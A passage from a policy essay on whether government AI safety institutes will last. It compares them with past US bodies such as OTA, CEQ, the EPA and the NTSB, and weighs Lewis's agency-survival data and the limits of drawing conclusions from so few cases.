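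The opposing argument is that governments can easily redirect an institution that has no legal duties. The US institute is the best evidence for it. ABC News reported that by November 2026 the institute's staff answered to the White House and it had stopped publishing its research. Neither change required a new law. For an institute's findings to have influence in the next policy window, the public has to see them.

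The legal scholar Gabriel Scheffler (2024) examines parts of the Affordable Care Act, the US health insurance law of 2010, that Congress or the courts later cut back or removed, in some cases before they had taken effect. Scheffler attributes this partly to "enactment-entrenchment tradeoffs", in which lawmakers have to choose between getting a measure passed and making it hard to undo. The British and US governments made that kind of choice in 2023, when they opened their institutes quickly by not asking a legislature for powers. The AI Security and Innovation Act involves the same tradeoff, since its optional publication and five-year limit probably made it easier to support.

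The history of pollution control gives each side some support. Before 1970 the federal air pollution office had about 1,000 employees and weak powers. The evidence it had spent years collecting helped the EPA propose national standards within 30 days when the law required them. Leicht imagines a similar future for the AI institutes. But Nixon's cabinet-level Environmental Quality Council had neither a statute nor duties, and critics dismissed it as ceremonial within months.

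Events since 2024 have weakened part of Leicht's case against early rules. After the defeat of SB 1047, California still regulated the same companies through SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. New York and Illinois have passed their own laws. These laws are binding, though they require less than some advocates wanted.

The two sides are also closer than they appear, since Leicht wanted governments to write the institutes into law and Watney warns that one administration's institutions may be "gutted by the next". They could agree to give the institute itself duties, such as publishing its findings or telling the legislature when a company refuses access. These duties would burden companies much less than a license or a ban. A White House that wants to control what its testers publish would probably still resist them.

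### Regulators and advisory offices

The British and US institutes were never meant to be regulators, which is a largely valid objection to the whole comparison. They measure what models can do and advise others, so they are closer to OTA and CEQ than to the EPA. Lewis estimated in 2004 that a regulatory agency had about a 48% chance of surviving fifty years and other agencies about 25%. The lower figure is the better starting point for a testing body, and it may be too high, because Lewis left out purely advisory agencies. The objection does not apply to the EU AI Office, which can fine companies.

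If the objection is right, the institutes' prospects look worse, since OTA closed after 23 years and CEQ survived with a much smaller staff. OTA also had legal protections that the institutes lack, including a statute and an exemption from sending its budget through the White House budget office. Lewis found that agencies with that exemption had close to a 60% chance of surviving fifty years, compared with about 20% for others. OTA's closure shows that even strong structural protection can fail when few people outside an institution depend on it.

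The National Transportation Safety Board is a more encouraging comparison, because it is an expert office that has lasted since 1967 without power over companies. It investigates accidents and recommends changes, but it cannot order an airline to adopt them. Unlike either AI institute, it has legal independence. Its members serve fixed terms, the law limits how many can come from one party, and it sends its budget request to Congress at the same time as to the White House. People also notice its results easily, because it explains disasters they have seen on the news. Watney suggests a similar body for AI accidents.

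### Too few cases to separate the causes

The other, more damaging objection is that there are too few cases. The table contains nine institutions, but only the five American ones from the 1970s are old enough to have known outcomes. Six features that an institution either has or lacks can combine in 64 ways, and five institutions cover at most five of them.

The features also occurred together. Air pollution caused visible harm, and efforts to control it had wide public support, a strict law and groups willing to sue. Noise had less of nearly all of these, so it is impossible to say how long the noise office would have lasted with better lawyers but the same small public following. The three lasting institutions are not independent of one another either. The EPA enforces the Clean Air Act, and the same few groups brought many of the lawsuits under both that law and NEPA.

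Larger studies reduce this problem but do not solve it. Lewis could compare hundreds of agencies and control for their function and for divided government at their founding. But he had no direct measure of outside support, so he used the type of work an agency did as a rough substitute. His data also do not record whether citizens could sue to enforce an agency's duties. We can therefore test enforceable duties and organized supporters, two of the most promising explanations in these cases, least well with his statistics.

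The cases are more useful for ruling out simple claims. The noise office is enough to disprove the idea that a statute guarantees survival. The lead lawsuit shows how a protection worked, but the cases cannot show how much of the EPA's long life that protection explains.
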